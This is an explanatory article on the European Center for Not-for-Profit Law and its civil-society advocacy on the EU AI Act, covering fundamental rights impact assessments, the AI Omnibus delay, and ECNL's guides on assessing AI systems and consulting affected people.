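# The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and civil-society advocacy on the EU AI Act

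## What ECNL is and how the EU AI Act works

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is a non-governmental organisation in The Hague that works on civic space, meaning people's legal and practical ability to associate, assemble and speak. Since 2021 it has tried to shape the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, first while the EU institutions were negotiating the text and later as they and national governments began to apply it. It has mainly called for organisations to assess how an AI system may affect people's rights before using it, and for firm limits on AI surveillance by police and security services.

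### Origins, money and staff

ECNL began in Budapest as an offshoot of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), a US organisation that advises on the laws under which charities and associations operate. ICNL's *Registration of ECNL* (2003) dates the registration to 19 June 2003 and acknowledges support from USAID, the American government's aid agency. In its early years, ECNL helped countries in Central and Eastern Europe write laws for NGOs while much of the region was preparing to join the EU. It moved to The Hague in 2018, and its present legal form, a Dutch foundation, dates from 28 November of that year. The Hungarian company remained active after the move, and ECNL's *Public Benefit Annex of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law* (2020) covers its activities for 2019.

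ECNL is a small organisation, with an income of €2.74 million in 2025 and an average of 18 full-time posts, two fewer than in 2024 (*Annual report 2025*, 2026). Its largest funder was the EU, whose lawmaking it lobbies to influence, with about €980,000, a little over a third of its income. ECNL publishes the amounts and dates of its EU grants but not their subjects, so it is unclear whether any of that money pays for work on the AI Act. The Ford Foundation gave €604,000, followed by the Sigrid Rausing Trust, the Oak Foundation and the Packard Foundation, while businesses contributed 1% of income. Cuts across the sector and the end of US government funding left a gap of up to a tenth of the annual budget, which ECNL closed partly by reducing spending on conferences and events from €129,000 in 2024 to €14,000 in 2025.

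Marlena Wisniak drafted ECNL's first full position on the Act in 2021, with support from Vanja Skoric and Francesca Fanucci. ECNL's *Team* page now lists Wisniak as Head of Digital, Karolina Iwańska as senior legal advisor in the same field, Fanucci as Head of Law and Policy, and Skoric as Director of Creatives and Development. Before joining ECNL, Wisniak worked on content governance as a lawyer at Twitter and led the Partnership on AI's work with academics and civil society, according to *Marlena Wisniak*, her contributor profile at Tech Policy Press.

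ECNL specialises in the law of associations, and its *Annual Activity Report 2020* (2022) links its work on AI to protest. People organise demonstrations and campaigns online, and governments can respond with internet shutdowns, censorship and biometric mass surveillance. People who expect a camera to identify them at a march may stay home, so surveillance can harm freedom of assembly as well as privacy. In *Affiliate in the Spotlight* (2022), a profile of itself for the digital rights network EDRi, ECNL also complained that officials treated an online consultation or a workshop with technical experts as sufficient public participation, and that many civil society groups stayed away because terms like "artificial intelligence" intimidated them. By then it had represented international NGOs on the Council of Europe committee that prepared a treaty on AI, and had urged the European Commission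 not to put global competitiveness ahead of fundamental rights.

### The AI Act in brief

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws such as the AI Act. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each amend the proposal, and both must adopt the same text. The Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023 in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which they and the Commission settle the final text. After formal votes in spring 2024, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

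Duties under the Act depend on an organisation's role and on how risky the system is. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, which the 2021 draft called the "user", is the organisation that uses the system. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with software that scores welfare recipients for risk. If a company sells the software to several towns, the company is the provider and each town is a deployer. If Amsterdam builds its own, the city has both sets of duties.

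| Tier of risk | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scraping the internet to build face databases; inferring emotions at work or in schools; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | A ban |
| High | Systems for welfare, hiring, credit or policing | Providers document the system, manage its risks and register it; deployers have duties of their own |
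| Limited | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Everything else | No specific duties |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The bans began to apply in February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a law of that year, postponed them. These duties include the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that certain deployers must carry out before first using a system. The Act does not cover AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though it is of a type on the high-risk list, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the high-risk duties.

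The Act borrows its procedures from EU product safety law, which also covers toys and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Providers mostly do this themselves, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Technical standards supply much of the detail. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has approved is presumed to comply, and the authority then has to prove otherwise. The Act's legal basis is also consistent with this product-law approach. Niestadt explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for Parliament, that the Act rests on the treaty article that lets the EU improve the functioning of its single market.

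ECNL's main objections to the draft concerned the approach it inherited. In *ECNL Position Statement on the EU AI Act*, Wisniak (2021) argued that classifying systems by their intended purpose would miss misuse and side effects, and would encourage providers to describe that purpose in whatever way lowered the risk classification. Wisniak also argued that self-assessment creates a conflict of interest. Above all, the draft regulated dealings between providers and users but gave nothing to the people on whom the systems are used, who had no remedy if harmed. Wisniak wanted every AI system to start with a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), an older practice rooted in UN standards on business and human rights. It evaluates whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the technology achieves it, and whether a less intrusive method would do.

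Businesses have mostly made the opposite complaint, that the Act costs too much and slows innovation. Researchers are divided, and Niestadt cites some work finding that some of the transparency requirements may slow innovation and other work that treats the Act as guardrails that could raise public trust. These objections do not fully address ECNL's, because a rule can be expensive for a provider and still give no remedy to the person it was meant to protect.

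Parliament and the Council partly addressed the critics' concerns. The final Act lets anyone report an infringement, and gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Iwańska and colleagues credit civil society with both changes, though they took part in the advocacy themselves. They also note that the right to complain is weak, because the authority doesn't have to issue a decision on a complaint.

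National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for EU institutions, and the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. A single product can involve several of them. Suppose an American company with a representative in Ireland makes an AI polygraph and the Polish border guard buys it. Ireland would supervise the provider and Poland the deployer. If the maker were French and the buyer were Frontex, the EU's border agency, France and the European Data Protection Supervisor would share supervision. The Act also creates a board of member states, a scientific panel and an advisory forum with seats for civil society. National human rights institutions can demand a system's documentation when they need it to fulfil their mandate.

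### How ECNL works

ECNL works more like a legal advice office than a protest movement. It proposes article-by-article changes to legislation while the text can still be amended. In the 2021 position, for example, it asked legislators to delete a clause that let authorities bypass the conformity assessment for "exceptional reasons of public security", and to widen the public register of high-risk systems to show who uses each system and for what. It also writes legal opinions on national bills. In 2020 it wrote them on drafts in the Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and France that restricted assembly, association or funding, and ECNL reports that Commission staff used these opinions in their dealings with those governments.

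ECNL uses joint letters to show that other organisations share its position. In 2025, more than 40 organisations signed a letter it coordinated, asking the Commission to investigate Hungary's facial recognition law. ECNL also writes practical guides for the people who will have to apply a rule. One of them, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes deployers through a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The institute also paid ECNL €36,421 in 2025, with no purpose listed in the accounts. ECNL also trains other NGOs through workshops on AI and human rights and a free online Learning Center.

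Much of the influence ECNL seeks depends on being present when experts draft texts. According to its *Our partners* page, ECNL staff sit on a Council of Europe steering committee for digital technologies and the OECD's civil society advisory council, among other bodies. ECNL also joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in August 2023. GNI's *ECNL, Muhammad Muzahidul Islam, DRF join GNI membership* (2023) describes the initiative as taking a "rights-based approach built on inclusion, transparency, and accountability".

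### The 2024 report on enforcement

The fullest example of ECNL's advisory work is *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, published in August 2024, the month the Act entered into force. The European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic funder of public interest groups, commissioned it. The fund explained in *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* that it wanted help directing money to organisations able to litigate, gather evidence, campaign and build coalitions around the new law.

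Iwańska and colleagues observed that the Act leaves a great deal to later documents: guidelines on what the bans cover, a template for the FRIA, codes of practice, and technical standards. Whoever helps write these documents decides how wide the exceptions become, and industry would take part in any case. Iwańska and colleagues therefore sorted the opportunities to contribute by urgency and attached a date and a task to each.

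Their first advice to civil society was to coordinate, because resources are scarce and the Commission would otherwise receive contradictory submissions. They recommended that groups agree on candidates for the advisory forum and demand regular consultation with the AI Office. Groups should also collect examples of existing systems that the bans ought to cover, with the legal reasoning, in time for the Commission's guidelines, and have a prototype FRIA template ready for the AI Office by early 2025. At national level, they advised groups to resist laws authorising live facial recognition and to watch whether governments appointed independent authorities; they already had doubts about Italy and Denmark. They were less hopeful about standards, because companies employ most of the experts on the responsible European committee. They therefore advised most groups to send comments through the European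 Trade Union Confederation, which had a seat on the committee and was coordinating work on fundamental rights.

Litigation came later in the plan. The authors considered asking the EU's Court of Justice to annul the national security exemption and the exceptions to the facial recognition ban, but a member state or an EU institution would have had to bring the case within two months of the Act's publication. They thought this unlikely and conceded that challenging the national security exemption "might be a lost battle". Test cases against particular systems seemed more useful to them, though some would have to rely on data protection or equality law because the Act offers so little redress.

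The paper recommends that funders pay for coordination and research as well as campaigns, and support anyone who wins a seat on the advisory forum. It also calls on them to finance test cases, match groups with technical experts for defined tasks, and offer emergency grants outside the usual cycles, since some deadlines were only weeks away.

Part of this advice came from experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Civil society groups told ECNL that their access to the Commission had been good but often depended on personal contacts in Brussels that national groups lacked. ECNL expected the Commission to be less receptive under the AI Act, where it and civil society want different things on policing and migration. This expectation is plausible, but the evidence is limited to an online survey, interviews with four people, all from civil society or policy research,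 and ECNL's own observations.

ECNL also had a stake in the advice. It was telling a grantmaker to fund the kind of work it does, and it offered to co-lead the litigation group and named itself as the contact for the standards group. However, the Act's reliance on later documents is a matter of record.

### Allies and the division of labour

ECNL usually works on the Act with other organisations. The central one is European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network that ECNL joined as an affiliate in 2021. EDRi coordinates the AI coalition, which in June 2024 sent the Commission evidence on systems that the bans should cover. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, led Protect Not Surveil, the coalition on AI in migration. It also joined ECNL and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in pressing for civil society seats on the advisory forum. ECNL convened an informal group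 on technical standards, whose members included Access Now, the consumer organisation BEUC and Amnesty International's technology programme.

Others lead on national questions or particular cases. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, worked with Amnesty's German section and consumer groups for stricter national limits on biometric identification. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) wrote the legal analysis of the Hungarian law with ECNL, EDRi and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union. The European Civic Forum works more in ECNL's older field. The forum's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its mission since 2005 as winning recognition from EU institutions for civil society's role in participation, equality and solidarity. ECNL's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) links to alerts on the forum's Civic Space Watch site about Dutch and Bulgarian measures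 against protest and free expression.

Advocates disagree about who should stay outside these coalitions. Iwańska and colleagues warned against legitimising longtermist groups, which give great weight to humanity's distant future and therefore to the risk that AI could end it. They argued that such groups draw policymakers' attention away from harms that people already suffer, but offered no evidence of this. Not every digital rights group avoided working with them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which ran the civil society coordination group on the Digital Services Act, had worked with the Future of Life Institute and others on a joint proposal for the code of practice on general-purpose AI. ECNL's authors wanted a wider range of groups to review that proposal because its section on risk was not grounded in fundamental rights.

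## The campaign for fundamental rights impact assessments, 2021 to 2026

ECNL published its own scheme for regulating AI in March 2021, a month before the Commission's draft Act. The Commission had already announced that it would concentrate on high-risk systems. In ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights*, Wisniak objected that this would leave all other systems without oversight. She wanted regulators to look at a system's effect on rights before settling its risk level.

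### The March 2021 proposal

Under the scheme, every AI system would start with an HRIA. A regulator or independent expert would oversee it, people whom the system might affect would contribute, and the public could read the findings. If a system failed on legitimacy, effectiveness or intrusiveness, the process could end there. The HRIA would lead to one of three outcomes:

- a ban, for systems inherently incompatible with fundamental rights, the rule of law or democracy, such as facial recognition that enables mass surveillance and risk assessment tools for criminal justice;
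- a moratorium, for systems with severe effects on rights, followed by a second HRIA at which a permanent ban had to be a genuine possibility;
- regulation, for everything else.

An assessor would then use five criteria to assign each regulated system one of five risk levels, from low to high. Each level would have its own safeguards, which would have to be in place before anyone could use the system.

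| Criterion | Raises the risk level | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | Widespread data collection, easy misuse | Strong human control, a system that people can understand |
| Severity of impact | Many people affected, high stakes such as detention | Few people affected, minor decisions |
| Causal link | Harm that is hard to trace to anyone | Clear responsibility at each stage of development |
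| Compliance mechanisms | Weak internal checks | Audits, testing and monitoring |
| Potential for remedy | Harm that is hard to spot or undo | Accessible complaints, reversible harm |

For every criterion, the assessor would also ask whether marginalised groups would suffer more than others and whether they had taken part in the assessment. Where the evidence was uncertain, the higher level would apply.

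ECNL did not specify how much each criterion should count or who would have the authority to score it, so two assessors could have put the same system on different levels. A company could also have lowered its rating by citing its internal policies, which would have restored some of the reliance on companies' own accounts that ECNL wanted to avoid. Requiring an independently overseen HRIA for every AI system, even spam filters, would have taken many assessors.

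### From the Commission's draft to the 2023 deal

The Commission's draft did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. It placed most duties on providers, while users mainly had to follow the provider's instructions. In July 2021, Wisniak asked legislators to give users parallel duties, including a human rights impact assessment before they deployed a system and further assessments while they used it. She argued that users are best placed to understand the setting and the people affected. For example, a town that buys a welfare risk score is likely to know better than the software company who claims benefits there and what a high score will lead to.

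Parliament adopted a version of this idea in June 2023. Article 29a of its text required deployers of almost all listed high-risk systems to carry out a FRIA. They had to check that the use was lawful and plan how to reduce the harms they found. A deployer that could not produce such a plan was barred from using the system. Larger deployers also had to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible. The Council's text had no equivalent, so Parliament and the Council had to negotiate the FRIA in trilogue.

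Civil society groups tried to protect it there. In July 2023, 150 organisations backed Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which called on all public and private deployers to conduct and publish a FRIA before each deployment of a high-risk system. In September, more than 60 organisations signed a letter, reproduced in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators*, that presented the FRIA as a safeguard for the rule of law. The signatories endorsed Article 29a and compared it with the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act already required of very large platforms. They insisted that it cover police forces, and they wanted to remove the new clause that let providers exempt their own systems, because a public authority using an exempted system would also escape its duties.

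By this point the campaign was asking for less than ECNL had wanted in 2021. It now sought assessments only for high-risk systems, and deployers would carry them out themselves. The December 2023 deal kept the FRIA but required it of fewer deployers, and it dropped the duties to consult affected groups and to refrain from using a system without a plan.

In 2024, ECNL, Liberties and the European Civic Forum wrote that they had "successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for FRIAs." ECNL wrote the two 2021 papers itself, drafted and coordinated the September 2023 letter with the same two partners, and was one of 13 groups that drafted the July 2023 statement. Both 2023 texts came after Parliament had adopted Article 29a, so they may have helped to defend the article but can't have led Parliament to adopt it.

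ECNL was an early and persistent advocate in a broad campaign. Wisniak drew on criticism of the draft from two academics, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, and thanked six outside reviewers, among them the law professor Lilian Edwards and EDRi's Sarah Chander. She also cited a Council of Europe consultation in which respondents preferred HRIAs to other ways of governing AI. In September 2023 more than 150 academics signed a separate appeal for FRIAs organised by the Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre. None of these documents shows whose arguments persuaded the negotiators.

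### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the final Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from three groups of deployers: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, apart from critical infrastructure. A private company that screens job applicants with AI therefore needs no assessment unless it provides public services, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

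Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint procedures.

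In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, but it must update the information when circumstances change. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority on an official template. The deployer may be exempt from reporting if an authority has allowed the system to bypass the conformity assessment on public security grounds, an exception ECNL had wanted deleted.

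The amount of information made public depends on the deployer. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA. Banks and insurers have no such duty, so their assessments go only to the authority. Police and migration authorities register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. They file little more than contact details and a link to the provider's entry, and don't have to include the FRIA summary.

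### How the law compares with ECNL's demands

| ECNL's demand | The Act |
|---|---|
| An assessment for every AI system (2021), or every high-risk system (2023) | Most listed high-risk uses, but only some deployers |
| Independent oversight (2021) | The deployer assesses itself and notifies the authority |
| Ban or suspend systems with unacceptable effects (2021) | The deployer lists the risks and says what it will do if they materialise |
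| Involve affected people and civil society | No duty to consult; a recital suggests it |
| Publish the findings | A summary from most public authorities; nothing from private deployers, police or migration authorities |

ECNL wrote *Packed with loopholes* (2024) with Liberties and the European Civic Forum a few weeks after Parliament approved the Act. The paper identified five flaws in the law: the exceptions to its bans, notably on biometric surveillance; the exemption for national security; providers' power to exempt their own systems; weak standards for FRIAs; and the lack of a guaranteed role for civil society.

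The three organisations' main objection to FRIAs was that a deployer must list possible effects on rights but has no clear obligation to decide whether they are acceptable or to prevent them. A city could record that its fraud detection system may wrongly flag migrants, set up a complaints desk, and start using the system. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights still binds public authorities when they apply EU law, and discrimination remains illegal whatever the FRIA contains. ECNL answers that enforcing such general principles usually takes case-by-case litigation, which has not prevented violations in the past. The objection is strong because an assessment before deployment was supposed to make some of that litigation unnecessary.

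The organisations are also right to complain about secrecy. Police and migration authorities do not even have to reveal that they use a high-risk system, although uses such as surveillance of protesters and lie detectors for asylum seekers helped prompt the campaign.

The self-exemption clause can make the FRIA irrelevant. ECNL and its partners feared that providers would present a system as doing only preparatory work when its output shaped the decision. National authorities would have to find such cases, possibly without enough money or staff. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights shares part of this concern. In a press release, it called on authorities to apply the clause narrowly and on the Commission to revise it if providers misuse it.

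The three organisations noted that NGOs can bring complaints for others only where consumer rights are involved, so an NGO could represent borrowers harmed by a credit score but not protesters identified by a camera. Civil society's only formal seat was on the Act's advisory forum. The Commission was slow to set up the forum, and ECNL was still complaining in May 2026 that it did not exist. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the forum had held its second meeting, at which members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs.

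### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, before anyone had to carry out a FRIA, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the AI Omnibus. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August.

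The final text of the AI Omnibus delays the duties for listed high-risk uses, including the FRIA, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, though ECNL and EDRi both describe the delay as 15 months. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

The new dates also affect systems already in use. A system on the market before the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A recital extends this to later copies, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling the same model. Because the exemption covers deployers as well as providers, a bank that buys an unchanged credit-scoring model in 2029 may not need a FRIA. ECNL and EDRi expect companies to rush systems to market before the deadline, and the exemption gives companies a reason to do so. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which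 was already in the 2024 Act. A welfare office using an older system may have no FRIA until then.

The Omnibus also changes how a FRIA relates to a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for risky processing of personal data. Under the 2024 version of Article 27, a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already covers some of the same material. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), published four days after the deal, welcomes this wording, which matches ECNL's earlier advice to deployers. ECNL had feared that lawmakers would let a DPIA replace the FRIA entirely.

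ECNL and its allies prevented a larger loss of transparency about systems that providers themselves declare not high-risk. The 2024 Act requires providers to register these systems in the public part of the database, with an exception for policing and migration. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, which would have left only an internal document that authorities could request. Parliament and the Council kept it, but the entry no longer has to include a short summary of the provider's grounds or a list of the member states where the system is available. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, for example that the system performs a narrow procedural task, but researchers cannot see from the entry why the provider thinks that condition applies.

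Several other changes affect how well FRIAs will work. Employers must now support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. ECNL fears that untrained staff will write poor assessments and hesitate to challenge a system's output. Equality bodies and other rights authorities must now request documentation under the Act through the market surveillance authority, though they keep any direct powers under other laws. The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery to separate legislation, lets more organisations process sensitive data to look for bias, and bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

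ECNL and its allies judged the result somewhat differently. ECNL's own article has the heading "Worst changes averted". EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organisations including ECNL, urged Parliament to reject the law outright and warned politicians against "presenting limited damage control as victories". Both texts criticised the Commission for relying on meetings mainly with companies when it prepared the proposal, and for not properly assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

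### The dispute over burden and duplication

Some industry groups wanted to abolish the FRIA or let the DPIA replace it. Their case is strongest for banks and insurers. A credit-scoring system uses personal data, so the bank will usually need a DPIA anyway, and the GDPR already requires it to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms". Unlike Article 27, the DPIA rules also require the organisation to assess whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate and, where appropriate, to seek the views of the people concerned.

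EDRi and its partners replied that most organisations use DPIAs to look mainly at data security. Some harms also have nothing to do with personal data, such as when a system disadvantages people because of its design or because it automates a decision that a person used to make. The nine organisations accept cross-references where a DPIA covers the point, but worry that deployers will cite it for everything and skip the rest. ECNL adds that DPIAs are not published. That objection is weaker for banks, because their FRIAs will not be published either, although the market surveillance authority will receive the results.

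According to the Omnibus's recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards were late, many national authorities did not yet exist, and keeping the August 2026 date could raise costs significantly. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased to have more time, though from August they still had to tell customers about chatbots. EDRi and its partners argued that guidance and better-funded authorities would have solved the problem without a delay, and that companies would have to prepare in any case.

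The late standards are a better reason for postponing providers' duties than for postponing the FRIA, since they cover how providers build and document a system. But the FRIA still depends on those duties, because a deployer needs the provider's information to identify the risks. Deployers also lacked the official template, which the Commission's own AI Office was responsible for supplying. Nobody has yet had to complete a FRIA under Article 27, so claims that it is too expensive, or cheap, are still predictions.

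There is better evidence that organisations need help. FRA (2025) found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. The agency urged the EU to keep to its timetable, although the finding could also be used to argue for a delay.

### The official template

The AI Office published a draft template on 16 November 2026, together with a notice on who must carry out a FRIA and when. The European Commission is inviting comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their systems. Once the final version is out, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

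Until then, deployers can turn to unofficial advice. For example, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded researchers and discusses the role of participation. ECNL had hoped in 2024 that the template would repair some of the law's weaknesses, and EDRi and its partners now want it to specify when a reference to a DPIA is enough. But the draft follows the list in Article 27. The AI Office can use the template to ask deployers whether they consulted the people affected, but only legislators can make consultation compulsory.

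## ECNL's methods for assessing AI systems and consulting the people affected

Article 27 specifies what deployers must describe, but not how to weigh the risks they find or consult the people at risk. ECNL has published a guide to carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covers weighing risks, and a Framework for Meaningful Engagement, which covers consultation. It also advised the Council of Europe on HUDERIA, an assessment method.

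### The FRIA guide

ECNL wrote the guide with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) came out eleven months before the AI Office's draft template and has a questionnaire of its own, which AlgorithmWatch helped to write. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a free online course, sets out the guide's five phases:

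1. Planning and scoping. The deployer defines the system and the setting in which it will use it, allocates resources, and decides who will carry out the assessment and whom to consult.
2. Assessing and mitigating impacts. The team works through scenarios in which the system harms people's rights, judges how severe and how likely each harm is, and chooses safeguards.
3. Deployment decision and public reporting. The deployer decides whether to use the system in view of the risks that remain, and publishes a summary of the findings.
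4. Monitoring and review. The deployer checks whether the safeguards work and updates the FRIA when circumstances change.
5. Consultation. Affected people or their representatives, outside experts and civil society contribute during all the other phases.

Under the UN standards on business and human rights, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people suffer it and how hard it is to put right. Likelihood is judged separately, so a rare harm can still be severe.

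The third phase goes furthest beyond what the Act requires. ECNL wants deployers to consider less intrusive options first, including using no AI at all, and to delay or abandon a system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. In the same course, Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute advises checking whether the assessment team has human rights expertise and a mandate to recommend against deployment. Without that mandate, a team may hesitate to criticise a system that its managers have already bought.

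The course also lists signs by which outsiders can recognise a good or bad FRIA.

| | Strong FRIA | Weak FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Rights considered | All those likely to be affected, with evidence or realistic examples | Only privacy, or a bare statement that risk is minimal |
| Consultation | Outside input, and what the deployer did with it | None, or input that had no influence |
| Safeguards | Specific measures with someone responsible and resources | General staff training, or the provider's assurances |
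| Alternatives | Less intrusive options and reasons for the choice | A justification of a decision already made |
| Publication | A plain-language summary that explains how to raise concerns | Confirmation that a FRIA took place, and little else |
| Follow-up | A plan for monitoring and review | No plan, or an inadequate one |

### A hypothetical benefit check

Suppose a city wants to use AI to screen 10,000 benefit claimants for fraud, and 2% of them commit fraud. The system catches 90% of the fraud and flags 10% of honest claimants.

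| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that the system finds nine out of ten frauds, even though 84% of the people it flags are honest. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them means many are wrongly flagged.

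In the planning phase, the city has to establish what happens when the system flags a claimant. A caseworker might quietly check the file, or payments might stop until the claimant proves their innocence. The city also decides who will do the assessment and contacts welfare recipients and migrant organisations, ideally before it signs a contract.

The assessment then starts from scenarios. One might involve a mother who shares a relative's flat without a formal lease. The system flags her address as suspicious, her benefit stops for six weeks, and she falls behind on the rent. The harm is severe because she depends on the money and may not get her home back if she is evicted. It is also fairly likely, since an honest claimant has a one in ten chance of being falsely flagged. ECNL suggests that migrant organisations can point out problems a technical team may not recognise, such as language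 barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing.

The average may also hide discrimination. If a fifth of the honest claimants are migrants and they receive half of the false flags, the system wrongly flags 490 of 1,960 migrants, or 25%. It wrongly flags 490 of the other 7,840 claimants, or about 6%. The overall error rate is still 10%, so the city will find the difference only if it compares the groups.

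Next the city looks for safeguards. It could remove the address data, require a caseworker to find independent evidence before stopping any payment, and raise the score at which the system flags someone. Suppose the stricter setting catches only 60% of fraud but reduces false flags to 2% of honest claimants. The city would flag 120 people correctly and 196 wrongly, so most people flagged would still be honest.

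When deciding whether to deploy the system, the city should also compare it with the alternatives. Checking 1,160 claimants at random would find about 23 cases of fraud, compared with the original system's 180, which is a real argument for the system. If a flag leads only to a brief file check and the gap between groups has closed, the city may be able to defend using it. But if people lose their income before anyone has checked the flag, or migrants still face four times the error rate, the city should not deploy it. No formula determines how many false accusations are acceptable for each fraud detected, so someone has to make that judgement and be accountable for it.

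If the city goes ahead, its public summary should give the expected number of false flags, the groups most at risk and how to complain. Anyone who wants the full FRIA may have to request it under freedom of information law. ECNL recommends asking the deployer first, because the supervisory authorities are bound by the Act's confidentiality rules. After launch, the city would count false flags by group, and reassess the system if the supplier retrained it or another department wanted to use it.

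A DPIA confined to data security would cover encryption, access to the files and the risk of a leak. The city could do well on every point while wrongly flagging 980 people, and the assessment would not reveal the unequal error rates or the lost rent money. The GDPR requires a wider assessment, but *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments*, a paper proposing a four-phase method, observes that guidance on DPIAs has concentrated on data protection and paid less attention to other rights.

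City of Amsterdam's *Citizen panel* describes how a council of welfare recipients and interest groups advised on Slimme Check, an algorithm that helped decide which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. The city eventually discontinued Slimme Check, though not necessarily because of the council's advice.

### The Framework for Meaningful Engagement

Consultation takes place throughout the FRIA, and ECNL had already published a method for it with the consultancy SocietyInside. Their *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* (2023) was intended for human rights impact assessments of AI. More than 300 people and groups from civil society, business and public service have since contributed to it. ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) keeps the original three elements.

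The first condition is a shared purpose that also matters to the people taking part. A company that only wants to know whether users understand its product does not meet it. The paper recommends finding a champion on the board and setting up an advisory panel early, even before the purpose is clear. It also recommends that engineers talk to outsiders directly, since companies often leave that to their public policy staff.

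The second element, a trustworthy process, has the most detailed instructions. Before starting, organisers should tell participants what they can and cannot change, so that people can decide whether it is worth taking part. They should begin while the organisation is still defining the problem, and continue through the choice of data, testing and use. To find the right people, they ask who will feel the effects directly, who cannot easily avoid them and who has relevant experience. If a group is hard to reach, a representative organisation, researcher or carer can speak about its situation. Organisers should also:

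- pay participants, including NGOs, for their time, and cover costs such as travel and childcare;
- provide translation and plain-language materials;
- consider an independent facilitator;
- protect participants' privacy and safety, since in some countries even attending a human rights meeting can be dangerous.

The third element is visible impact. The organisation decides at the start who will respond to the findings. Afterwards it records which suggestions it accepted, explains why it rejected others and reports back to the participants. Participants can comment again before deployment, and they also help evaluate the process.

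Version 2.0 adds more technical advice and lessons from two pilots, partly to make the Framework useful for large language models. Amari Porter, a fellow at ECNL, revised it under Wisniak's supervision after interviewing specialists. The new version advises developers to involve people in choosing training data, because apparently neutral information, such as a postcode in a CV, can stand in for race or class. Developers should also keep public logs of changes to a system, and can use machine learning to sort large volumes of comments into themes.

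Some of these additions fit poorly with the rest. Automated sorting may help a platform with millions of users, but it could bury a small group's serious objection in a broad theme. The authors recognise a similar danger in voting, where influential groups can drown out marginalised ones. In their inclusion checklist, they even suggest generating synthetic data points for underrepresented groups. They acknowledge the limits of synthetic data, but developers can't learn from it what only the missing people know.

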